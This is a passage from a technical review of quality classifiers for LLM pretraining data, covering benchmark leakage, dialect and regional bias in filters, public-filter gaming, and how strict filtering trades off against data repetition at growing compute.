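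Their second experiment removes most of that objection because it uses only one dataset. They ranked DataComp-LM's pages by how much each raised or lowered the UCE for seven chosen tests, kept the best 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. The average score on the seven tests rose at every step, by about 14 percentage points per bit. Scores on four other tests showed no trend.

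In FineWeb-Edu, keeping the best 20% raised the average on the seven tests from 59.1% to 61.9%. The average on the other four rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is within the variation between runs. DSIR, an importance-sampling method given the same target, gained only about one point on the seven tests and lost about one and a half on the others. Kim and colleagues attribute much of its weaker performance on the seven tests to a preference for documents of certain lengths, a flaw similar to that of the OpenOrca classifier.

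A page full of school science vocabulary is likely to explain school science too, so we can't tell from word counts whether the model learned the facts or just became more familiar with the wording. The measure also fails to rank datasets correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Kim and colleagues call their gains an upper bound because their filter was built with knowledge of the tests, unlike an ordinary quality filter.

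Still, benchmark results can influence an ordinary filter even if its training data contains no test questions. DataComp-LM chose instruction-style answers to train its classifier because models trained on the resulting pages did well on benchmarks. This fits with Wettig and colleagues' finding that part of that filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects.

### Do filters collect leaked test questions?

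A quality filter could also raise benchmark scores by favoring pages that contain the test questions. People post these questions online with their answers, and crawlers collect them. Training on these pages would raise scores without teaching the model anything general.

In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models from the research institute Inria, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested whether filters have this preference. They wrote out 35 benchmark questions as separate documents, each with its answer choices and solution, and mixed them with 99,965 pages from FineWeb. Fifteen questions came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K and ten from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers, two built on fastText and two on transformers.

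DataComp-LM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only that top 5%, the questions survive while 95% of the other pages disappear, so their share of the training text rises by a factor of

1 / 0.05 = 20

The dataset built with this classifier kept the top 10%, so the factor is 10. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions high, though less consistently. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, trained to recognise accurate and clear writing of any kind, did not raise their rank much.

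The filter probably raises benchmark scores because of the positive examples used to train the classifier. These come from OpenHermes and ELI5, which consist largely of short questions followed by direct answers and brief reasoning, the same form as a benchmark question with its solution. The classifier can therefore give high scores to such text without being trained on MMLU.

This experiment measures what happens to a leaked question once it is in the crawl, but not how many leaked questions the crawl contains. Multiplying a very small number by 20 may still leave a small number. The hidden documents also contained unusually little text besides the questions. A question in a long forum page would have less effect on the page's fastText score, although a quiz site with nothing but questions would score as high as the hidden documents did.

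The ranking also does not distinguish leakage from legitimate teaching. A classifier that ranks a copied MMLU question highly also ranks a tutor's worked example highly, and both could raise a score. Godey and colleagues found that the classifiers known to produce better models also ranked benchmark questions highest, which we would expect under either explanation.

Another of their results suggests that a filter can raise some scores without this preference. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens from each of four datasets. The model trained on the top 10% of text, as ranked by their own classifier, had about the same average score on five tests as the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, and both scored higher than the one trained on unfiltered text. But the five tests did not include MMLU, and their finished models did poorly on it.

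### How much leaked text is there?

Godey and colleagues looked for leaks in the training data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3 that used DataComp-LM's selection. They found 24% of MMLU's questions there word for word, compared with 1% in the data for the first OLMo. One source was an educational website that contained a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations.

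The filter is only one possible cause of this striking increase, because the two training sets also differ in other ways. The search also looked only for the question. It counted common phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" and missed copies with different formatting.

OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. If memorised leaks explained that entire gap, they would have added

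0.24 × 6.2 = 1.5 points

to its overall MMLU score. They probably explain less. EuroLLM-9B, a European model, had a gap of 6.4 points on the same questions, and the gap for Inria's 8-billion-parameter model was again 6.2. Questions that many websites repeat may simply be easier, or cover better-known facts. On the other hand, those models may have read some of the same leaked pages, so they are not a clean control. Godey and colleagues themselves caution against reading the gap as proof of memorisation.

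HellaSwag allows a slightly better comparison. About 19% of its WikiHow items appear word for word in OLMo 2's data. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 4.3 points higher on these items than on WikiHow items in general, while most other models scored 2 or 3 points higher. Because the matched items are only part of the test, OLMo 2's extra advantage over the other models would add less than half a point to its overall score.

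*DataComp-LM* had already checked more directly whether copied questions explained the high score. It searched the selected pages for MMLU questions that appeared together with one of the answer options, deleted those pages and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. Deleting the pages should have lowered the score if copied questions were responsible, but it rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, probably by chance.

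This is good evidence that word-for-word copies did not produce the MMLU result. It is also consistent with Godey and colleagues' experiment, because a filter can multiply leaked questions tenfold and still leave them too few, or too seldom repeated, for a model of this size to memorise. But the check, like DeepSeek's search for copied questions, misses reworded ones. A larger model may also memorise a page after fewer repetitions, and the result applies to MMLU, not to every test in CORE.

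Kim and colleagues ran a similar audit on a wider range of benchmarks. They looked for 13-word runs that test items shared with a sample of up to a million documents from each dataset. For nine of the twelve benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items had a match. For MMLU, the figure was 0.64% in DataComp-LM's data, 1.39% in FineWeb-Edu and 0.37% in C4. These figures are far below the 24% in OLMo 2's data, mainly because a million documents is a tiny part of such a dataset. They are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for counting leaked test items. The matches in C4 must be shared sources or common phrases rather than copies of the test, because C4 comes from a 2019 crawl, made before MMLU existed.

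Testing whether leaked benchmark questions explain the gain from filtering requires removing the leaked pages from both the filtered and the unfiltered text. *DataComp-LM* removed them only from the filtered text. Kim and colleagues came closer to this test with their own word-matching filter, which should be at least as likely to collect test questions as an ordinary filter. They deleted every document flagged for leakage from DataComp-LM's data, selected pages again and retrained. The filter's advantage over random selection shrank from 4.13 percentage points to 3.40, so the flagged documents accounted for less than a fifth of the original advantage.

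## What does a filter favour or discard without being asked to?

A quality filter responds to every difference between its two training sets, including those its developer never considered. For example, if the positive set comes from Wikipedia, it will contain the word "I" much less often than ordinary web pages do. Because the word helps tell the two sets apart, training gives it a negative contribution to a page's quality score. The filter therefore gives lower scores to diaries and first-hand accounts, although nobody chose to reduce their share of the language model's training data.

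Even a slight preference can change the training data a great deal, because the developer keeps only the top of the ranking. Suppose the scores of two groups of pages follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. A threshold that keeps 10% of the higher-scoring group keeps only 3.7% of the other, and one that keeps 1% of the higher-scoring group keeps 0.24% of the other. The stricter threshold therefore increases the lower-scoring group's disadvantage from a factor of 2.7 to 4.2.

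### Style and format

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether a page's style can change a filter's decision. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, telling it to keep every fact, add no new ones and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which grades pages for educational value from 0 to 5.

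Rewriting raised the average score from 1.19 to 1.49. At a threshold of 3, about 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted according to the paper's abstract, or 6% according to its detailed results. Many other pages scored higher but still fell short of the threshold. A review of a cup of tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 after its first-person account was rewritten as a report of what "a user" had done.

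Not all of this is error, because the FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from a language model's grades, and the grading instructions explicitly reward coherence and a clear, consistent style. But the rewritten tea review was hardly more educational than the original. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked master's students to grade 100 documents by the same instructions, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points below a language model's. The classifier therefore probably scores documents too high partly because of its training labels. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, since the researchers picked documents whose scores had changed most when rewritten.

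The FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two NVIDIA classifiers in the same experiment are transformers, so the 7% figure doesn't apply to fastText. Such rewriting should also change fastText's scores, because fastText scores a page by its words. Whether the score rises or falls would depend on the positive examples used in training. A filter trained on Wikipedia would probably score the rewritten tea review higher than the original, while DataComp-LM's filter might score it lower, since its positive examples include Reddit answers, where people often write in the first person.

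In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), Seo, Kim and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of examples as DataComp-LM's classifier and read the pages with the highest and lowest scores. They found many well-formed texts among the pages that scored 0%, especially ones resembling news articles. One described companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of the pages that scored 100% were nonsense that looked like code.

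They suggest that news scored so low because it is common in the web crawl used for negative examples and largely absent from the question-and-answer collections used for positive ones. Given the ratio behind the score, news would then score low however good the reporting is.

Seo and colleagues attribute the nonsense to the positive set containing more code and mathematics than the web does, and to fastText being unable to tell working code from symbols that resemble it. Averaging may make this worse. Ordinary prose mixes n-grams with positive and negative contributions, which partly cancel, but a page that repeats a few code symbols may have only positive ones. They were proposing a rival filter and give examples but no counts, so it isn't clear how often either mistake happens.

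Even the software that extracted the text can influence a filter. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes three fastText quality classifiers for Arabic, two of which used Common Crawl's ready-made plain text as low-quality examples. On test pages from the same source, these two classifiers had high accuracy but identified none of the high-quality pages. They may have learned to recognise the output of a particular extraction program rather than the quality of the writing.

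### The positive set's favourite subjects

DataComp-LM's positive examples disadvantage news, but other positive sets favour it. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. Four of the filters were logistic regressions on n-grams, like a two-label fastText classifier, and differed only in their positive examples.

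| Positive examples | Subject kept most often | Occupation kept most often | Occupation removed most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | news and media, 32% | game developer, 43% | home inspector, 31% |
| Wikipedia | research and universities, 26% | laureate, 35% | wedding planner, 21% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | news and media, 28% | correspondent, 32% | quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | news and media, 27% | correspondent, 38% | home inspector, 33% |

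The "kept" columns show the percentage of pages in each category that remain when a filter keeps only its top-scoring 10% of all pages, and the last column shows the percentage removed when it drops only the bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to subject and occupation, every cell would be about 10%.

Some of these removals may be reasonable, since much of what a home inspector puts online is probably advertising. But they would also leave a model with less training text on what home inspectors know about roofs and wiring. Lucy and colleagues found that the filters tended to score pages from less prestigious occupations slightly lower. Nearly every filter also scored individuals higher than organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors.

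### Wealth, dialect and region

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* applied its reconstruction of GPT-3's filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher on average.

Each effect was small, but together they add up. Doubling local home values went with a rise of one percentage point in the score. By the study's estimates, a newspaper from a fully urban county, in an area with $800,000 homes and 60% graduates, would score about 12 points higher than one from a fully rural county with $100,000 homes and 20% graduates. The measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

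Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The comparison of schools didn't control for what students wrote about, so differences in subject may explain some of the gap between rich and poor areas.

The scores also matched other standards of quality poorly. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. The scores of 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, and depended far more on which question the student had answered. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

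The other study, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined a list of banned words. C4, the web dataset cleaned with rules, excludes any page that contains a word from this list, which was originally made for a search engine's autocomplete feature. Dodge and colleagues used a dialect detector trained on tweets to estimate that the rule removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. They also grouped 100,000 of the excluded pages by vocabulary. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, and other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

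More recent measurements suggest that classifiers have the same tendency. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters, many of them built with fastText, and found that 13 gave lower average scores to African American English than to white mainstream English. About 0.03% of the pages in FineWeb were in African American English. In FineWeb-Edu, which a classifier selected from FineWeb, the share was 0.0009%, about thirty times smaller.

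These figures are less reliable than they look, because Deas and colleagues used the same dialect detector as Dodge and colleagues. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts that it had flagged as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the detector gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The comparison of the 16 filters used only pages above 80%, so part of the gap may come from filters correctly rejecting spam. Length may also contribute, because the pages in African American English were shorter on average and some filters favour longer pages.

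Language detectors discard some pages before a quality filter runs. Lucy and colleagues simulated removing the pages that four detectors scored as least English. One detector, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the pages did contain several languages, but the detectors also misclassified the names of people, places and products as another language. Asian pages had the lowest scores even after Lucy and colleagues accounted for subject and length. A country's national income was not significantly related to its pages' scores.

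A quality filter trained on English can score pages in other languages oddly. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* scored websites with ten fastText classifiers and found that DataComp-LM's classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29, compared with 0.0005 for English sites. Most English pages resemble the classifier's negative examples, which are ordinary English web pages. A Polish page resembles neither its positive nor its negative examples, so it probably gets a middling score. NVIDIA's Nemotron quality classifier scored non-English sites lower than English ones, with medians of 0.37 and 0.49.

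*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes multilingual versions of the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu filters. Models trained on the text these filters selected did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on existing filtered datasets. This is encouraging, but two filters can keep quite different pages and still produce similar benchmark averages.

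### How far filters agree, and what happens if they guide the crawl

The ten fastText classifiers in the *Host-Aware* study often gave high scores to different pages. Across 462,494 documents, scores from DataComp-LM's classifier and the Nemotron quality classifier had a correlation of −0.46, so pages that scored high on one tended to score low on the other. The documents were in many languages, and the two classifiers treat non-English text so differently that their scores may well conflict less on English pages. Scores from NVIDIA's three classifiers agreed with one another, as did scores from IBM's four topic classifiers.

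A crawler could also use classifier scores to choose which pages to collect. Common Crawl currently relies partly on harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. In one 2024 crawl, the share of a site's known pages that Common Crawl fetched had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the share of the site's pages that IBM's GneissWeb filter classified as good.

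The study proposes sampling three pages from every site and then crawling the highest-scoring sites in full. This can work because roughly half of the variation in scores lies between sites, so a few pages help predict how the rest of a site will score. In simulations with a small budget, the method collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same depth. The advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew. The simulations used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and nobody trained a model on the result.

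Guiding the crawl in this way would make a filter's biases harder to undo. Currently, a developer who distrusts one filter can apply another to the same archive. If the filter also determines which pages the crawler fetches, the pages it scores poorly never enter the archive, and no later filter can recover them. The study warns that some languages, regions and kinds of content could become underrepresented, and suggests reserving part of the crawl budget for exploring more broadly.

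### Why publishers could game a public filter

Anyone can download DataComp-LM's classifier, so a publisher can score a page, reword it and score it again before putting it online. Publishers have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search engines, and they may have similar reasons to want their text in training data. A company might want models to describe its products favourably, and a government might want them to repeat its version of events.

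FastText is especially predictable because each n-gram makes the same contribution on every page. But gaming a filter may not require knowing how it works. The rewriting by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz followed generic instructions, yet it got thousands of rejected pages past the threshold. They warn that malicious actors could use this weakness to promote an agenda, though they don't document a case. A crawler guided by scores would increase the reward for gaming the filter, because a few high-scoring pages could lead it to crawl a whole site deeply.

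A developer can make manipulation harder by keeping the classifier private or retraining it often, though a private classifier is harder for outsiders to check for bias. Deduplication also helps against a publisher who posts the same text on many sites.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to change the training examples so that an unwanted feature no longer separates the two sets. If news makes up the same share of the positive and negative sets, words typical of news reports should have almost no effect on a page's score. Nait Saada and colleagues removed a preference for short pages by using equally short negative examples. But the developer has to know about each unwanted feature first, and there may be many.

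Adding more varied positive examples is easier, but it doesn't reliably help. In the *AboutMe* comparison, the filter with the broadest positive set removed 33% of home inspectors' pages, the highest figure for any occupation in the table, presumably because its sources (Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages) contain little of their writing. Variety can also lower benchmark scores, as DataComp-LM found with a mix of sources like GPT-3's. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) added a pool of instruction-style examples to its classifiers' training data. For Arabic, the text these classifiers selected seemed to train a slightly worse model than unfiltered text did.

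Developers can also combine several classifiers, as NVIDIA did for its Nemotron-CC dataset with DataComp-LM's fastText classifier and two transformers. If two unrelated filters each pass 10% of pages, 19% of pages pass at least one of them and only 1% pass both. Keeping pages that pass either filter can recover text that one of them scores too low, while requiring both adds their biases together. Neither rule does much to reduce a bias that most filters share, such as the one Deas and colleagues found in 13 of 16 filters.

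The third remedy is to audit the discarded pages. Dodge and colleagues recommended against blocklists after examining what C4's list had removed. An audit needs enough text from each group to support a conclusion. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of four pretraining filters and three guardrail models, began with 102,727 documents, but only ten of the seventeen world regions it tracked had the 50 sentences needed for analysis.

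The people who judge the pages may also disagree. In the study by Deas and colleagues, annotators agreed substantially on whether a native speaker had written a text, but their agreement on whether it reinforced stereotypes was no better than chance. If a filter discards one group's pages more often, researchers would still have to train models with and without those pages to find out how much losing them harms the model.

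Outsiders often can't audit a filter because published datasets usually leave out the rejected pages and their scores. However, Dodge and colleagues released one version of C4 made without the blocklist and another made without any of the cleaning rules. Deas and colleagues later used the first version and found that the blocklist had made every dialect feature they measured less frequent.

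## How much of the web should be thrown away?

*DataComp-LM* tried three thresholds with its fastText filter, each on a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens.

| Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU | Average of all 53 tests (chance = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% | 21.4 |
| 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% | 21.5 |
| 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% | 20.3 |

The strictest threshold did best on CORE and MMLU, although the MMLU scores are all near chance and the wider average is almost the same at 10% and 15%. Rules had already removed most of the crawl, so DCLM-Baseline, the dataset built with the 10% threshold, has 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%.

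This experiment understates how much repetition strict filtering can cause. The strictest filter kept 1.6% of a pool of 7.85 trillion tokens, or about 124 billion. That was almost as much as each model needed, so hardly any text had to be repeated. A larger model needs more text and would have to repeat the same filtered data more often.

### The price in tokens

A common rule, which *DataComp-LM* takes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is that a training run makes near-optimal use of its compute at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would then need 20 trillion tokens, and the number of passes through DCLM-Baseline would be

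20 trillion / 3.8 trillion = 5.3

Keeping the top 20% of pages would roughly double the dataset and halve the number of passes to 2.6. This matters because repeated text eventually stops helping. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that it becomes significantly less useful than new text after about four passes.

The shortage is worse than this calculation suggests. DCLM-Baseline contains many near-copies, and *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it has only about 1 trillion tokens of distinct text, so the trillion-parameter model would train on the same material about 20 times. Developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

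### Reading the good pages again

One response is to accept the repetition and adjust the training. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through RefinedWeb, the rule-cleaned text from which the fastText filter selects its top 10%. The largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, so its ten-pass run used about 25 billion tokens of unique text.

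They found that the right amount of weight decay depends on the number of passes. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise particular pages. The figures below are CORE scores for DCLM-Baseline.

| Passes | Standard weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
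| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the standard weight decay, models trained on ten passes through the same data scored 6.1 points lower than models trained on fresh text. Doubling the weight decay narrowed the gap to 2.7 points, enough for the repeated dataset to beat a single pass through RefinedWeb. Its lead over RefinedWeb was larger on MMLU.

This supports strict filtering at moderate scale, but Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute. A developer who has enough compute for 50 passes through DCLM-Baseline would probably get a better model from five passes through the larger RefinedWeb. Good text also doesn't seem to stay useful for more passes than ordinary text. When Fang and colleagues repeated C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, the gains faded at a similar rate.

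They also tried repeating individual pages instead of the whole dataset. When they had far more text than they needed, a single copy of each of the best pages worked best, though only narrowly. When they had to choose 138 billion tokens from 280 billion that included many near-copies, taking up to five copies of the best pages and fewer of the others scored 41.2 on CORE, slightly better than the 40.4 from taking as many different pages as possible. The Olmo 3 developers' sliding scale of up to seven copies follows the same idea.

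Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, had already observed the expected reversal in models that match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a popular filter that keeps about 10% of them. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model trained on the unfiltered set scored higher. By then, training had gone through the filtered set about 35 times and the unfiltered set three or four times.

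The best threshold shifted in the same way when they ranked the pairs with a related filter. For a run of 32 million examples, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, while at 640 million the order reversed. Goyal and colleagues describe a model's error after n examples as

error = a × n^b + d

where b is negative, and a larger negative value means more useful data. They assume that repetition weakens b. After k repetitions it becomes

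b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

so τ is the number of repetitions that halves an example's usefulness. If b is −0.2 for the filtered pairs and −0.1 for the rest, then after τ repetitions a filtered pair teaches the model no more than an unseen pair from the rest.

The conclusion that a filtering threshold can't be chosen without knowing the compute budget should hold for text too. The figure of 35 repetitions may not, because these image models learn by comparing examples with one another, so doubling the dataset quadruples the possible comparisons.

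### Finding more pages worth keeping

A developer can also get more good text by improving the filter's recall. Su and colleagues, at NVIDIA, scored English Common Crawl pages with DataComp-LM's fastText classifier and two classifiers of their own. The latter two take embeddings as input and were trained to predict the grades that two large language models gave pages for educational value. The researchers sorted the pages into 20 equal bins by each classifier's scores and gave each page the highest of its three bin numbers, so a page reached the top bin if any classifier scored it in the top 5%.

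If the three classifiers had agreed completely, the top bin would have held 5% of the pages, and if their scores had been unrelated, it would have held

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

It held 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that the classifiers agreed very little. In a separate check on one monthly crawl, the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers agreed on only 10% of the pages that at least one of them approved.

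Combining classifiers more than doubled the supply of text without making it noticeably worse. On 13 crawls, DataComp-LM's classifier marked 11% of the text as high quality, and the combined classifiers marked 25%. Models of 8 billion parameters trained on these selections averaged 58.4% and 59.4%, respectively, on ten tests.

The usual rules had removed 18% of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly, so Su and colleagues also limited those rules to pages with low quality scores. In a trial, this raised the MMLU score from 54.1% to 57.5% and left the average score on the other tests almost unchanged.

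Finally, they had a 12-billion-parameter language model rewrite the lowest- and highest-scoring pages. It turned the low-scoring pages into Wikipedia-style prose and the high-scoring ones into question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts. Replacing the low-scoring pages with their rewrites raised the average score from 52.5% to 54.0% but lowered MMLU by about a point. In a mix that repeated the best pages eight times, replacing four of the repeats with rewritten text raised the average from 55.8% to 56.7%. They did not check the rewritten text for accuracy, and they suspect that errors in it may explain the lower scores on some tests.

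The table compares the results after training on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the dataset in question.

| Dataset | Distinct web tokens | Rewritten tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | – | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.0 trillion | – | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.4 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 0.6 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 59.0% | 60.1% |

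Nemotron-CC contains about four times as much distinct text as DCLM-Baseline, and models trained on it matched those trained on DCLM-Baseline. The high MMLU score of the model trained on Nemotron-CC's best part calls for more caution, because nearly half of that part is generated questions and answers, some of them multiple-choice. The model may have gained practice with the test's format as well as knowledge.

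A training run of one trillion tokens is too short to show the advantage of a larger dataset. Su and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, against 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and was half a point ahead on average. This shows that the dataset can support a long run, but not how much the extra text helped, since they trained no equivalent model on DCLM-Baseline and Llama's training differed in other ways.

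### Keeping everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the loosest threshold of all, which is to keep every page. They asked how good a model a dataset could produce if compute were no constraint. For a dataset D, this is

L*(D) = the lowest loss over all model sizes and all lengths of training

Training on the whole crawl wasn't possible, so the experiments used random samples of DataComp-LM's 240 trillion tokens. A filter keeps about the same share of a random sample as of the whole, so the samples preserve the relative sizes of the raw and filtered datasets. Most experiments used a sample of 670 million tokens and five filters from the DataComp-LM pipeline.

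| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | pages that fastText identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | pages that pass these three rules and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
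| DCLM-Baseline | the top pages by fastText quality score, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

For each dataset, they trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time and tuned the weight decay. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia.

Even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes, models with 15 million parameters trained on the raw sample seemed unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on the first four filtered sets. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw sample than on any of the five filtered sets, if trained for long enough. The loss curves crossed sooner for larger models. As compute increases, the raw sample goes from being the worst dataset to the best.

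DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 14 million tokens is very little for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb set contained. The raw sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

The English filter alone discards 72% of the text, so much of what the filters removed was probably not junk in the usual sense. Much of the raw sample's advantage may therefore come from pages in other languages. That would still count against the filters, which were supposed to improve the loss on English text.

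### Shuffled words and random letters

Mohri and colleagues next added text that was certainly bad. One kind was extra crawl pages with the words of each page shuffled. The other was random strings drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters.

Shuffled text and random strings both hurt the 15-million-parameter model in any amount. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled text than without it, except when the shuffled text was eight times as large as the original sample. In that case, its loss was still falling when training ended. Random strings mostly did little harm to large models, and a small amount helped slightly.

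A shuffled page still shows which words belong together. A model that reads "Paris the France of capital is" can learn that Paris and France are related. The random strings contain nothing to learn, but a large model can easily tell them apart from real text and treat them separately. The shuffled pages did make the model worse at predicting the first word of a document, because no earlier text indicates whether the words will be in order.

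A simple mathematical model shows why size could matter. Suppose a linear model has to learn several unrelated tasks, some useful and some not, and has room for only r patterns. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the importance of all the patterns in the data, in descending order. The error caused by the lack of room is the sum of the squares of those left out:

excess error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

If three patterns have importance 3, 2 and 1, a model with room for only two has an excess error of 1, and a model with room for all three has none. Junk can therefore displace useful patterns in a small model but not in a large one. This result assumes that the inputs for each task are completely distinct. That assumption fits random letters better than fluent bad advice.

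Text that looks normal but is wrong should be more harmful. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn the error. In a second simplified model, they work out what a filter gains by removing such pages. Let P be the share of relevant text that supports the right answer, r the share of that correct text that the filter keeps, and w the share of incorrect text that it keeps. The loss then improves by

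−log(P + (1 − P) × w / r)

The filter helps if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong text than of the right text, but there is little to gain if most of the text is already correct. In one survey, a language model judged pages from the crawl that were related to MMLU questions. For medical genetics, it found an average of 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 refuting ones, which makes P about 0.92. Even a perfect filter would then lower the loss by only 0.08. The survey covered four subjects, chosen partly because their keywords are rare, and is weak evidence about topics on which many web pages confidently state mistakes.

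### When would the raw crawl win?

The amount of training needed for the raw text to overtake RefinedWeb grows quickly with the size of the crawl. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten through one of 10 billion. Fifteen times as much text therefore required about 150 times as much training. For a model with 80 million parameters, the raw text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but did not on the largest. Larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, needed fewer passes.

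Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from these crossing points to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the crawl. Both methods gave a crossing point near 10³⁰ operations.

At six operations per parameter per token, the first assumption implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on the whole crawl about 42 times. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both forecasts compare the raw crawl only with RefinedWeb, which was built without a quality classifier, so they don't predict when fastText quality filtering will end.

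The largest known training runs are about a thousand times smaller than 10³⁰ operations. Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database of notable models is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a run of 10³⁰ operations would come in 2031. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which hardly changes the date.

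That date could be too late or too early. About half the models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run may already exist. But the figures in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* include fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop making their training runs longer.

### How much weight the forecast can bear

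The forecasts extrapolate far beyond the measurements. The full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample, and 10³⁰ operations is more than a billion times what the billion-parameter model needed to reach its crossing point on that sample. The fitted lines match the measured points very closely, but they may not stay straight over so large a range. The two forecasts also rely on the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. On these figures, the compute needed to reach the crossing point rises roughly with the square of the crawl's size. If the true exponent were 2.2 instead of 2, the crossing point for the full crawl would be seven or eight times higher.

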